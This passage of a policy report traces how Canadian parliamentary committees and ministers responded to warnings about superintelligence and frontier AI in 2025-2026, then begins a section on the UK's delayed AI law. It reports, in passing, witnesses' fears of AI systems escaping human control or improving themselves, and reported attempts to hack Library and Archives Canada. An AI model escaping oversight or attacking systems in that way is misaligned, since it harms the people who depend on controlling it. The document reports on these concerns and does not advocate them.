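Champagne answered some of these complaints with amendments that named seven classes of high-impact system, including those used in hiring, health care and policing, and added duties for developers of general-purpose AI. But he proposed them after the hearings had started, which annoyed members who had been questioning witnesses about the original text. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal researcher whose work underlies much of modern AI, was among those who wanted Parliament to pass the bill anyway and improve it later.

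The committee then stalled on the privacy clauses and never reached AIDA. On 6 January 2025 Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and, with it, the bill. Unlike private members' bills, AIDA had a minister's backing and a share of the government's time. It failed partly because the Liberals had no majority and had tied it to a long, contentious privacy bill.

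The Liberals won the election that April under Mark Carney, who appointed Evan Solomon as the country's first AI minister. The government did not reintroduce AIDA. Committees in both chambers opened their own inquiries, and this time some witnesses discussed human extinction.

### The Commons ethics committee

In September 2025, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (the ethics committee) agreed to study the challenges of AI and how to regulate it. Its chair, John Brassard, is a Conservative, and the other members are Conservatives, Liberals and one member of the Bloc Québécois, which runs candidates only in Quebec. The New Democrats won too few seats in 2025 to sit on committees.

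In late November the committee heard from Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has warned about superintelligence for many years. Bourgon thought a global shutdown of advanced AI was not politically feasible yet. He proposed that countries build an "off-switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional arrangements they would need to stop dangerous development together if they later decided to. Members asked where countries might negotiate this. Bourgon mentioned the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but was not sure which would be best, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

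Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour testified on 1 December. They ran Conjecture, an AI safety company, but both also had ties to ControlAI: Leahy was an adviser and Alfour had helped to found it. According to the committee's *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, Leahy asked Canada to do three things:

1. Publicly recognise superintelligence as a security threat that could cause human extinction.
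2. Begin negotiating an international agreement to prohibit it and restrict its precursors.
3. Prevent anyone from developing it on Canadian soil.

Leahy's main precedent was the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It is encouraging because rival powers signed it during the Cold War and every country eventually joined. But manufacturers soon had substitutes for those chemicals, whereas companies that want superintelligence do not regard narrower AI as a substitute for it.

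Alfour said that states should not act against their own interests on blind trust. In his view, a country could safely stop its superintelligence projects on its own, because it could not control the result and so would lose nothing by stopping. He wanted countries to restrict data centres and hacking skills only by agreement, because these also have economic or military value. His position is more cautious than that of the Sanders–Casar bill, which would not wait for an agreement.

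The Conservatives pressed hardest on rival countries. Gabriel Hardy, a Quebec MP, compared AI to social media, which governments had been slow to regulate, then asked whether Canada would fall behind if it stopped and others didn't. Michael Barrett, from Ontario, asked the same about Russia and China, and whether Canada could use AI to defend itself against theirs. Alfour agreed in part, saying that until someone builds superintelligence, there is a real race, and countries gain from having stronger systems that they can still steer. But he thought everyone would lose once people could no longer steer a system. Nobody knows when that point will come, and Leahy told the committee that people might not recognise the first superintelligence until it was too late.

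The government's national AI strategy at the time put commercialisation first, standards second, and talent and research third. Jacob Mantle, another Conservative, asked whether that was the right order, and Leahy said it was not.

The Liberals asked more about what Canada could do. Linda Lapointe asked how useful the Canadian AI Safety Institute was and what it should measure. Alfour suggested measuring how many people a company needs to develop its next model, since a number close to zero would mean that AI was improving itself. Lapointe found the testimony "very disturbing" but was confident that countries could agree on rules. Her colleague Abdelhaq Sari was less hopeful. He asked whether the witnesses wanted to halt the development of these systems or their use, because Canadians mostly use AI built elsewhere. Leahy wanted to regulate development, and added that he enjoyed many AI products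 already on sale.

Luc Thériault of the Bloc was the most sympathetic. He called AI "a monster in the making" and invited the witnesses to answer people who dismiss such warnings as alarmist. He also complained that Solomon cared more about AI's economic benefits than about regulating it, and that Solomon did not want to meet the committee. Solomon did appear two months later, on 5 February, according to the committee's *Evidence* (2026).

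None of these members directly challenged the claim that superintelligence could cause extinction, though this doesn't mean they accepted it. They had only five or six minutes each, and Hardy pointed out that other witnesses had been very positive about AI. The members' main doubt was whether Canada could do anything about the danger if bigger countries carried on.

Three more advocates of tough action appeared by video on 2 February 2026, and they disagreed about what to ask for. David Krueger, who teaches machine learning at the University of Montreal, called for an international slowdown or pause and said it should be every country's top foreign policy priority. He thought superintelligence was about five years away. If necessary, he would get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, which he considered possible because so few companies are involved.

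Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wanted superintelligence banned until it was shown to be safe and had wide public support. He also asked for stricter liability and for Canada to support AI built for particular purposes, such as detecting cancer. Max Tegmark, who chairs the same institute, barely mentioned a ban. He wanted Canada to regulate AI like medicine, requiring companies to prove a product was safe before selling it. The same rule would apply to a chatbot that endangered children and to a system that might overthrow the government. In the committee's *Evidence of meeting #25*, he predicted that American companies would threaten to leave Canada and then stay, as OpenAI had done in Europe. European releases so far mostly support his prediction, though no country has yet enforced a rule as strict as his.

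Barrett asked Aguirre what the minimum safeguards should be, but doubted that safeguards would change much because companies were building what customers would pay for. Aguirre replied that drug companies also want profits but still have to show that their products work safely. Lapointe observed that the committee had heard from only one woman about AI, and asked whether female researchers saw the danger differently. Krueger named several who share his concerns, including Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, and said that the field as a whole has too few women.

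Tegmark's proposal became easier to argue for after the Tumbler Ridge shooting later that month. But the ethics committee does not appear to have published a report on its study by early December 2026, so it has not yet adopted or rejected any of these requests.

### Three Senate committees

Canada's 105 senators are appointed, and most belong to groups with no party line. The Conservatives are the only national party with a Senate caucus. Senators' questions are therefore weak evidence of where the parties stand, but senators have more time than MPs for long inquiries and do not face re-election.

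The Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights began its study on 23 February 2026. Its *Evidence* (2026) gives the subject as AI's effect on human rights and economic security, especially for vulnerable groups and the right to work. ControlAI says it testified to this committee and to the one on transport and communications. In April, according to The Wire Report's *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026), a witness told a Senate committee that the federal government should recognise superintelligence as a national and global threat and ban its development, to protect democracy and prevent extinction. Leahy had asked MPs for much the same in December.

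The human rights committee's findings were mostly about work and inequality. In the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the committee found no clear overall effect on the number of jobs, but thought that AI might leave young people with fewer entry-level positions. It also found that AI could deepen existing inequalities and that employers were increasingly using AI to monitor their staff. The committee called for an approach based on human rights. These findings follow from its terms of reference, which covered work and vulnerable people and would have been hard to extend to the risk of human extinction.

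The transport and communications committee was studying AI in the information and communications industry. It heard Leahy, by then ControlAI's US director, on the same panel as Emily Laidlaw, a professor of cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, according to the Senate of Canada's transcript. These committees typically heard about extinction risk this way, as one subject among several in a study of something else.

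The Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology took the broadest view. It held six meetings between February and May, heard 29 witnesses and published an interim report in June. On 26 February it heard from Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn about the dangers of AI and shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on it. He told senators that people would create digital beings more intelligent than themselves, and that "we have no idea whether we can stay in control". He warned just as insistently about nearer dangers, such as new viruses and lethal autonomous weapons. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, testified the same day. Bengio testified two weeks later.

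The committee reported that many experts, including some who had invented critical AI technologies, had warned it of an existential threat to humanity. It made seven recommendations but did not recommend banning superintelligence. Four covered AI literacy, wider adoption, inclusion and preparing workers for disruption, and two covered control of Canadian data and AI that reflects Canadian values.

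In the remaining recommendation, the important one for frontier AI, the committee asked the government to "urgently" create a comprehensive legal framework for AI, with testing before release and an independent regulator to enforce it. This would correct two of AIDA's main faults, because the regulator would not answer to the industry minister and the government would have to consult widely first. The committee also pointed to legislation elsewhere that Canada could learn from, including California's SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047.

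The committee argued for regulation as much to build trust as to address danger. It cited a survey by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which only 34% of Canadians were willing to trust AI, among the lowest rates in 47 countries. The committee thought people would use AI more if they trusted it more. A rule written to build trust would probably focus on the products people use rather than on what companies do before releasing them.

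The committee also wanted the precautionary principle to guide the law. In Canada, this means that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone a decision when there is a risk of serious or irreversible harm. Governments have applied it mainly to the environment, but also to nuclear safety and Covid-19. The principle closely resembles the argument for prohibiting superintelligence, so a committee that accepted it and believed its witnesses could have recommended a ban. The committee instead left the global governance of superintelligence, and emergency planning for it, to a later stage of the study.

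### What witnesses asked for and what they got

The social affairs committee has made the most comprehensive recommendations on regulating AI of any Canadian committee in this Parliament. The table compares them with the main requests made to the Commons ethics committee, which heard more detailed proposals about superintelligence.

| Request to the ethics committee | Witnesses | Social affairs committee's interim report |
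|---|---|---|
| Recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat | Leahy | Reports experts' warnings but does not recommend that the government endorse them |
| Negotiate an international prohibition or pause | Leahy, Alfour, Krueger | Leaves global governance for future study |
| Prohibit superintelligence in Canada | Leahy, Alfour, Aguirre | Not recommended |
| Require safety tests before release | Aguirre, Tegmark | Recommended |
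| Have an independent authority check the results | Aguirre | Recommends an independent regulator |
| Strengthen liability | Aguirre | Mentions liability rules as a model to consider, but does not recommend a specific change |

The most successful requests were those that would also help with ordinary harms. Senators who had heard from a paediatrician and a child protection group about chatbots could support testing before release without deciding whether Hinton was right. Only the danger of superintelligence could justify the first three requests, and senators would have had to judge that danger on the testimony of a few witnesses.

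The choice of committees also mattered. ControlAI presents superintelligence as a national security threat that calls for a treaty, but the committees that heard this evidence were responsible for ethics, industry, human rights, social affairs and communications, not security or foreign policy. The social affairs committee said that defence and national security questions might be better suited to other committees. A senator there could take the warning seriously and still think someone else should act on it.

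Two other Commons committees have studied aspects of AI. In April, the heritage committee recommended that the government require clear labels on AI-generated content, according to CFJC Today's *AI content should be labelled, heritage committee says* (2026). The industry committee, which had handled AIDA, held its last hearing on AI in strategic industries on 16 June. Nello Giuliani, writing for the disarmament group Mines Action Canada, said members had discussed autonomous weapons and public trust, and that a report was due in the autumn.

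The full Senate, sitting as a committee of all its members, also questioned Solomon about AI on 14 April, according to its report of the session. Rosemary Moodie, who chairs the social affairs committee, opened a Senate inquiry, a debate that ends without a vote, into the need for safe and productive AI. On 9 June one speaker raised reports of AI firing missiles in Iran and an effort by technology companies to stop people from using AI to design biological weapons, according to the Senate of Canada's *Need for Safe and Productive Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In another speech published by the Senate, one senator argued that voluntary action alone would not be enough and called for international mechanisms and public commitments from the leading AI companies, although these commitments would still be voluntary unless a law backed them.

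### The statement of June 2026

The demand that no committee had adopted became a cross-party statement in June, shortly before the government published its national AI strategy. ControlAI had briefed more than 120 MPs and senators over about nine months. Its *Campaign Statement* distinguishes the many benign AI systems from superintelligence, and says protecting Canadians from superintelligence "must be a national security priority". The only specific request is for Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligent AI, modelled on arms control.

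The statement asks for much less than Leahy did in December. It says that Canadians need protection from superintelligence developed at home as well as abroad, but it does not call for a Canadian law against it or mention precursors. A government could therefore do what the signatories want without introducing a bill, regulating a company or slowing any Canadian research, at least until other countries agreed to a treaty. That probably made it easier for members of rival parties to sign.

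The campaign's count of 33 supporters appears to include every Bloc Québécois MP. Its list has only 13 entries, made up of 12 individuals and Martin Champoux, who signed "on behalf of the MPs of Bloc Québécois". That leaves 21 supporters for the Bloc, which matches the size of its caucus. The party won 22 seats in 2025, but one of those MPs, Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay, now sits as an independent and has his own entry.

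| Party or group | MPs | Senators |
|---|---|---|
| Bloc Québécois | 21 | – |
| Conservative | 4 | 1 |
| Liberal | 3 | – |
| Independent Senators Group | – | 2 |
| Canadian Senators Group | – | 1 |
| Independent | 1 | – |
| **Total** | **29** | **4** |

The 29 MPs make up 8.5% of the 343-seat House of Commons, and the four senators make up just under 4% of the Senate. The coalition includes members of three parties, but 21 of the MPs belong to the Bloc. The other eight make up about 2% of the House. The Liberals won 169 seats in 2025 and the Conservatives 144, so very few members of either party have signed. No New Democrats or Greens have signed.

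Champoux's signature is hard to compare with the others. It doesn't show that each of his colleagues has studied the subject or would have signed individually. But a caucus position is more useful than 21 separate signatures if it means the party will vote together. It also commits the Bloc's leader, Yves-François Blanchet, who is one of the party's MPs.

None of the supporters was a serving minister, but all three Liberals were former ministers. Judy Sgro was immigration minister two decades ago. Jonathan Wilkinson held the environment and natural resources portfolios under Trudeau, and Carney left him out of cabinet after the 2025 election. Steven Guilbeault, a former environment minister, resigned from Carney's cabinet in November 2025 over an energy deal with Alberta. Their support is more than symbolic because all three know how a government makes decisions. They no longer had to defend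 the government's policy, so they were free to sign.

The four Conservative MPs are William Stevenson, Joël Godin, Cathay Wagantall and Arnold Viersen. The senators are Colin Deacon, Tony Loffreda, Kim Pate and Mary Jane McCallum. McCallum attended the first meeting of the human rights committee's AI study, according to the committee's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2026), so at least one supporter was involved in the Senate's work on AI.

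The Bloc's support also brings some influence in committees. Commons rules reserve one of the two vice-chair posts on most committees for an opposition party other than the largest, and the Bloc is the only one big enough to qualify. Champoux holds that post on the heritage committee and Thériault on the ethics committee. Vice-chairs help plan a committee's work and can suggest witnesses, but they cannot make it recommend a treaty.

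### Autumn 2026

When Parliament returned in September, Canadian politicians were following alarming news from the AI companies. The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) described a heated argument in which heads of major AI companies called for action and President Trump strongly opposed it. Within two weeks, Transluce reported the failed attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada.

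On 29 September, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge shooter, Prime Minister Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. Karadeglija (2026) noted in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* that it was unclear whether Carney meant a new bill or one the government had already introduced.

The existing bill was C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the government introduced on 10 June. It would restrict access to social media for people under 16, make chatbot companies responsible for protecting users from harmful content, and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce the rules. Ridder (2026) reports in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* that Tessari L'Allié called it a good first step whose value would depend on the details. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer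 scientist in British Columbia, wanted the government to do more about chatbots that flatter users and agree with whatever they say.

C-34 would do little about loss of control, because its AI duties apply to chatbots and not to how companies develop or test the models behind them. The social affairs committee's report said that the bill was not a comprehensive framework and that other uses of AI still needed attention. The proposed commission could still be useful later. The committee thought that Canada should have a single independent AI regulator, and gave the commission as an example of such a body.

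No Canadian bill or motion to prohibit superintelligence appears in news coverage from September to early December, nor does any parliamentary vote on the June statement. Reporters could easily have missed a petition or a short speech, but they probably would have noticed a bill like Alex Sobel's in Britain. The Bloc could raise the subject, because opposition parties choose the motion for debate on a few days each session. Such a motion would not bind the government, but every party would have to vote on it, which would show how much support the treaty idea has beyond the 33.

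Legree (2026), in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda*, reported on 1 December that members of several parties were interested in a permanent committee on AI. The case for one is fairly strong. At least six committees have studied AI since the 2025 election, and Leahy and Tessari L'Allié have each had to explain the same danger to more than one of them. A permanent committee could build expertise, track the government's promises from year to year and question the minister regularly. But other committees might then leave AI to it, including the defence and foreign affairs committees, which would have to examine any treaty.

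The social affairs committee must submit its final report by 31 December 2026, unless the Senate extends the deadline. Superintelligence is among its priorities for the rest of the study, so it could still recommend the negotiations that the 33 supporters want.

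## Canada: the national AI strategy and the government's agenda

Mark Carney created the post of AI minister in May 2025 and gave it to Evan Solomon, a former journalist. In his first speech as minister, Solomon said that Canada would focus less on warnings and regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. By November 2026 he was calling the danger of an AI system going rogue "a real concern". The government had two digital bills before Parliament by then, but neither would regulate how companies develop frontier AI.

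### The sprint and the strategy

Solomon began work on a new national AI strategy in October 2025 with what the government called a national sprint. Cultural Policy Hub's *Canada’s National AI Strategy* describes a 30-day public consultation that ran alongside the work of a 28-member expert task force. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), the task force delivered 32 reports and the consultation drew more than 11,300 respondents, the most in the industry department's history. The main themes included risk-based regulation and liability laws, so ministers had heard calls for binding rules well before the cross-party statement of June 2026.

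The sprint took a month, but the strategy took another seven. Carney launched it on 4 June 2026 under the title *AI for All*. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) put the spending at more than C$2 billion and noted that the government had already announced some of the measures. The main aims in Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) are economic:

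- raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034
- help create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031
- support a 3% increase in GDP, worth nearly C$200 billion
- build a public supercomputer by 2031

The first of the new strategy's six pillars is protecting Canadians, whereas the previous strategy put commercialisation first. The government's stated reason is that people will not use technology they consider dangerous, so "Trust is not a brake on innovation". This is a sensible argument for making chatbots and hiring software safer, but it gives little reason to regulate a model that a company is still testing, because the public does not yet have to trust that model.

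Conservatives and independent experts called the strategy "very short on details", Global News reported in *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*. Ha (2026), in *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*, criticised the lack of detail on safety.

### Frontier AI in the strategy

The 50-page strategy never mentions superintelligence, human extinction or loss of control. It celebrates Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as founders of modern AI but leaves out their warnings that the technology could escape human control. Its closest reference to these risks is a polling figure showing that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, which it treats as a sign of low trust and poor AI literacy.

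Four of its commitments bear on frontier AI:

- C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to track emerging risks, do technical research and evaluate models
- work with frontier companies and other countries against "cyber and national security threats from advanced AI systems"
- support for research on Canadian models with safety "at their core"
- shared methods for evaluating AI, developed with Germany and other allies

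The second is the most relevant to the incidents a month later, since it could cover an AI agent that breaks into Canadian systems. But it relies on cooperation, and the government did not propose requiring companies to report such an incident or let officials examine a model. The strategy also promises work on watermarks for AI-generated content, a certificate for trustworthy AI products and money for technical standards. These measures would mostly help people choose between products already on sale.

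A short profile of LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, comes closest to describing the control problem. LawZero wants to build AI that can oversee the agents companies deploy, and its stated mission is to keep "increasingly capable AI" aligned with human interests.

However, the strategy also says the government wants Canada to lead an international effort to develop open-source AI, which would make Canadians less dependent on a few foreign companies. Open models are cheaper to adapt and easier for outsiders to inspect, but the strategy does not discuss the risk that nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is released.

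### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

The government set up the institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, so the strategy roughly doubled its funding. Solomon says that the institute works on model testing, evaluation, release and incident reporting, and that Canada has partnered with Britain to track alignment problems (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*).

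The institute has no power to demand access to a model, make a company report an incident or stop a release. If it found a dangerous model, it could warn ministers, but they have no AI law that would let them stop the model either. The institute also sits within the industry department, which promotes AI. Critics of the failed 2022 bill objected to putting the commissioner who would have enforced it in the same department.

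The Canadian institute's budget is also small, at C$50 million in new investment. Britain's AI Security Institute gets about three times that amount every year (£80 million). The Canadian government says in *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) that the strategy makes safety "paramount", but the institute's share is less than 2.5% of the announced spending. A programme to help artists and other creators use AI also gets C$50 million.

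A small institute can still do useful research and share testing with its foreign partners, but it is less likely to notice trouble by itself. Transluce was the first to publicly describe the attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada, months after they happened.

### Demand by demand

Solomon talked to legislators while his department was preparing the strategy. One senator, quoted in the Senate of Canada's *Senators' Statements* (2026), said that the minister's opening at an event in March was planned for five to eight minutes but lasted 45. But the strategy could hardly have been a response to the two most important requests. The cross-party statement came out just before the strategy, and the Senate social affairs committee's interim report came out later, since it discusses a bill that ministers introduced six days after the strategy.

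The table therefore covers what the government had done by early December 2026, in the strategy or since.

| Request | Who asked | Result | Already government policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make protection from superintelligence a national security priority | Cross-party statement | Partly adopted: the strategy covers security threats from advanced AI but not superintelligence | Work on AI security was |
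| Negotiate an international prohibition | Cross-party statement | Ignored: Canada has proposed an international board, but not a ban | No |
| Pass a comprehensive AI law with testing before release | Social affairs committee | Not adopted | No, though the 2022 bill had some similar aims |
| Create an independent AI regulator | Social affairs committee | Partly adopted: ministers have proposed regulation of online safety and privacy only | Yes, for those two areas |
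| Apply the precautionary principle | Social affairs committee | Ignored | No |
| Improve AI literacy, adoption, inclusion and support for workers | Social affairs committee | Largely adopted | Yes |
| Keep control of Canadian data and reflect Canadian values | Social affairs committee | Largely adopted | Yes |
| Require labels on AI-generated content | Commons heritage committee | Partly adopted: work on watermarks, with no legal requirement | Yes, in a voluntary code from 2023 |

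The government agreed most readily where it already had a policy, so these matches are poor evidence that the legislators influenced it. It offered little or nothing on requests that would have required a change of direction. Ministers do not seem to have publicly rejected the proposed treaty, so its supporters have no official argument to answer. Meanwhile, they have gained support. Ishual (2026), who leads ControlAI's Canadian campaign, wrote in late November in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* that more than 40 parliamentarians now backed the statement, up from 33 in June.

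### Online safety and privacy

The government has concentrated its legislation on the people who use AI products and the data that companies hold about them.

| Measure | What it would do about AI | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bill C-34, Safe Social Media Act | Make major chatbot companies protect their users | In the Commons heritage committee |
| Bill C-36, Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act | Regulate personal data and automated decisions | Introduced on 15 June, with no reported passage |
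| Review of the Privacy Act | Update rules on the government's own use of personal data | Promised in the strategy |
| Law on developing or testing frontier AI | – | No bill |

C-34 has got further. By 5 December the committee had one day of testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The bill's duty of care would require large social media platforms and major chatbot companies to each write a digital safety plan that satisfied the Digital Safety Commission. Most of the argument in committee has been about the ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of online hate, not chatbots.

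Geist (2026) criticised ministers in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* for leaving dozens of key issues to future regulations. One MP defended this by claiming that a bill covering them all would be 1,500 pages long. The 2022 AI bill had drawn a similar complaint.

Bill C-36 would replace a privacy law that is more than 25 years old. The Government of Canada (2026) calls the bill a cornerstone of the AI strategy. Gowling WLG notes that it contains no separate AI act but has rules on automated decisions. The bill would also bring back the maximum fines of the 2022 AI bill.

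In *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026), Parliament Audit expects the law behind those fines to take effect in about 2030, with a new regulator enforcing it instead of the independent privacy commissioner. The parliamentary record from the summer shows no debate on the bill after its introduction. In September, Rijo wrote in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (2026) that the bill's fate depended on the autumn sitting. In November, Solomon still described it as legislation he had tabled.

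The Liberals now have the majority they lacked when the 2022 bill died, so the opposition can amend C-34 only if the government agrees. The government could probably also pass a frontier AI law if it wanted to, so the lack of a bill reflects its priorities more than the number of seats it holds.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, six of them at its secondary school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its systems flagged messages about gun violence. Some employees wanted to alert the police, but the company decided the messages did not show a credible and imminent plan. It contacted the police only after the shooting. Solomon then summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa, and the company promised to report such cases more readily.

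Critics cite the case because OpenAI itself wrote the rule on when to tell the police, applied it and decided afterwards how to change it. No Canadian law required the company to report what it had seen, and no regulator had checked whether its threshold was reasonable. When Canada joined another voluntary arrangement in November, Global News quoted a response telling anyone wondering how well the industry's own standards work to "go talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge".

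A legal duty to report might not have saved those lives. Police had already been to the shooter's home over mental health concerns, so a report from OpenAI might have added little, or it might have finally led them to act. A broad reporting duty would also send the police many private conversations from people who were never going to hurt anyone. These are reasons for a regulator or Parliament to choose the threshold carefully, but they don't justify leaving the choice to the company.

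The Tumbler Ridge case has influenced the government's agenda more visibly than any warning about superintelligence. Marc Miller, the minister responsible for C-34, mentioned it when he defended the bill before the heritage committee. The case has also shifted the agenda towards chatbots, although the argument against voluntary standards applies equally to how companies test their models, where the company also decides what counts as dangerous and whom to tell.

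### After the summer's incidents

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety fears in September, Solomon told reporters that such warnings were not new and that both regulatory and technical solutions existed. As a regulatory solution, he cited the privacy bill, saying its new regulator would "hold these big companies to account", according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026). That regulator might act if a developer misused personal data, but Coxon worried about companies building self-improving AI.

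A week later, at a conference in Montreal, Solomon called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing". Asked whether AI posed an existential risk, he replied, "We take all the risks seriously". The Canadian Press observed that this was not a direct answer.

He also announced that Canada and Germany would put up to C$300 million into LawZero. Canada would provide half, three times what the strategy gave the Safety Institute. LawZero's main project, Scientist AI, is an attempt to design a system that is trustworthy from the start. Solomon explained the investment in November by saying, "To solve the alignment problem, you've got to build better AI." Even if Bengio succeeds, OpenAI and its rivals could keep using their own designs unless a law or their customers made them change.

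In an interview with Bloomberg in mid-September, Carney proposed an international "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 financial crisis and Carney once chaired. Solomon later said that countries would use the board to cooperate on testing, evaluating and releasing models and on reporting incidents. Asked on 23 September whether Canada was leading this effort, he said that it was "advocating alongside our partners", then turned to Canada's chatbot rules and its funding for Bengio, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026).

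The financial board has no legal power over banks and relies on national regulators to enforce its standards. Canada has such a regulator for banks but not for frontier AI, so Parliament would have to create one before the government could enforce the new board's standards. The proposal also falls well short of the cross-party statement, because it would not prohibit anyone from building superintelligence. A stability board could still help governments notice a dangerous model and respond together, and its inspectors might later be useful for a treaty.

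Carney promised on 29 September that Parliament would address AI safety, but no frontier AI bill followed. Canada signed the Paris Call on 9 November. Critics called the declaration weak, and for Canada the criticism is fair because signing did not oblige ministers to introduce a law. The promise of outside testing "where appropriate" also leaves the companies that signed, including OpenAI, with much the same discretion they had before Tumbler Ridge.

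At a press conference in Vancouver the next day, Solomon described the alignment problem as a system that "goes rogue and does something else", and accepted that regulation was less certain at the frontier than for products such as medical devices. This was a clearer acknowledgement of the danger than anything in the strategy, but for a domestic response he still pointed to privacy, deepfakes and the Safety Institute.

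### Data centres, sovereignty and Washington

The government wants large investments from companies that a frontier AI law would regulate. According to the strategy, Canada will need 5.5 gigawatts of commercial AI computing capacity by 2030, and the government expects large foreign cloud companies to supply much of it. In early September Solomon published principles for new data centres, under which operators should limit water use and avoid shifting electricity costs onto other Canadians. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic signed them. Ottawa will not enforce the principles, and Solomon said enforcement was up to provinces and municipalities, which have jurisdiction over data centres. That explanation would not work for frontier AI, which raises questions of national security and foreign policy.

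Ministers also want Canada to depend less on those companies. The strategy describes AI as a game dominated by "hegemons and hyperscalers" and warns against relying on platforms that a foreign government can withdraw. Later in June, the US government demonstrated that risk by restricting access to two Anthropic models. In July, Nichols (2026) reported in *Q&A* that Solomon saw AI as a foundational technology for which Canada needed sovereign alternatives.

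The best-known alternative is Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, appeared with Solomon in Montreal and dismissed numerical estimates of extinction risk as a "gut vibe check". He also warned against letting a few Silicon Valley companies set the rules and "pull up the ladder behind them". Under the strategy, a new C$500 million fund could take stakes in promising Canadian AI firms. A government that owns part of a developer might be slower to stop one of its models, which is another reason to make the regulator independent. But sovereignty can also support regulation, because a country that wants control over the AI it uses should want its officials to be able to examine it.

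Relations with the United States make ministers more cautious. President Trump calls warnings about AI taking over the world a hoax, and most frontier developers are American. Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies in June 2025 after he broke off trade talks over it. According to *Here’s what you need to know about Ottawa’s new policies* (Karadeglija, 2026), the government moved a year later to block rules that would have made streaming companies help fund Canadian content. Yet the same month it introduced Bill C-34, which could bring large fines for American platforms. Ministers seem readier to risk a dispute with Washington over children's safety, where voters can easily see what the law is for.

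### What Canadians think

Canadians are wary of AI. In polling cited in the strategy, 34% thought AI was good for society, 36% thought it was harmful, and half saw it as a threat to humanity. The KPMG study that the Senate social affairs committee cited on trust also ranked Canada 44th of 47 countries for AI training and literacy. Only 24% of Canadians had received any AI training.

The government has responded by teaching people about AI. In September, the day after Coxon's resignation, Solomon announced a C$13 million course for the public. Training may reassure people who fear AI because they have never used it, but probably not those who share Hinton's and Bengio's concerns. The polling also does not show what kind of threat people had in mind, or whether they would support a ban, compulsory testing or neither.

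The most visible protests have been against new AI data centres. People marched in Vancouver in June, and Global News' *Ottawa lays out plan for AI data centres as community backlash grows* described concerns about noise, electricity and water. Solomon's principles followed within ten weeks. They are voluntary, but they directly address the protesters' complaints, which is more than supporters of a superintelligence treaty have so far obtained.

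## The United Kingdom: a promised law and the pressure to deliver it

The British government promised a law on frontier AI more than two years ago and still hasn't introduced it. Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour then won a large majority, so it had the votes that Canada's Liberals lacked when their AI bill died.

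### A bill that kept moving

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for the session, the new government said it would seek to legislate on developers of the most powerful models, but it did not list an AI bill. That November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that a law in 2025 would turn companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties. By June 2025 he had delayed the legislation until the next session and was planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright. This tied a few duties on a small number of developers to a much larger dispute between AI companies and the creative industries. Canada's ministers had made a similar choice when they attached AIDA to a privacy bill.

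On 17 November 2025 a peer asked about the government's plans for AI legislation. The minister replied, "I cannot confirm the timing of any such Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025).

ControlAI had meanwhile been collecting signatures in both Houses for a statement that recognised superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and called for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The number of signatories passed 100 in December 2025. Labour members could sign easily because the rules it called for went no further than their own manifesto had promised. Alex Sobel made the same argument to his party in LabourList on 15 December and attributed the delay to competing priorities.

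On 10 December, Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating room beside the main chamber. A minister has to reply to debates there, but Parallel Parliament (2025) explains that members cannot call a vote on the topic.

### Peers raise the subject

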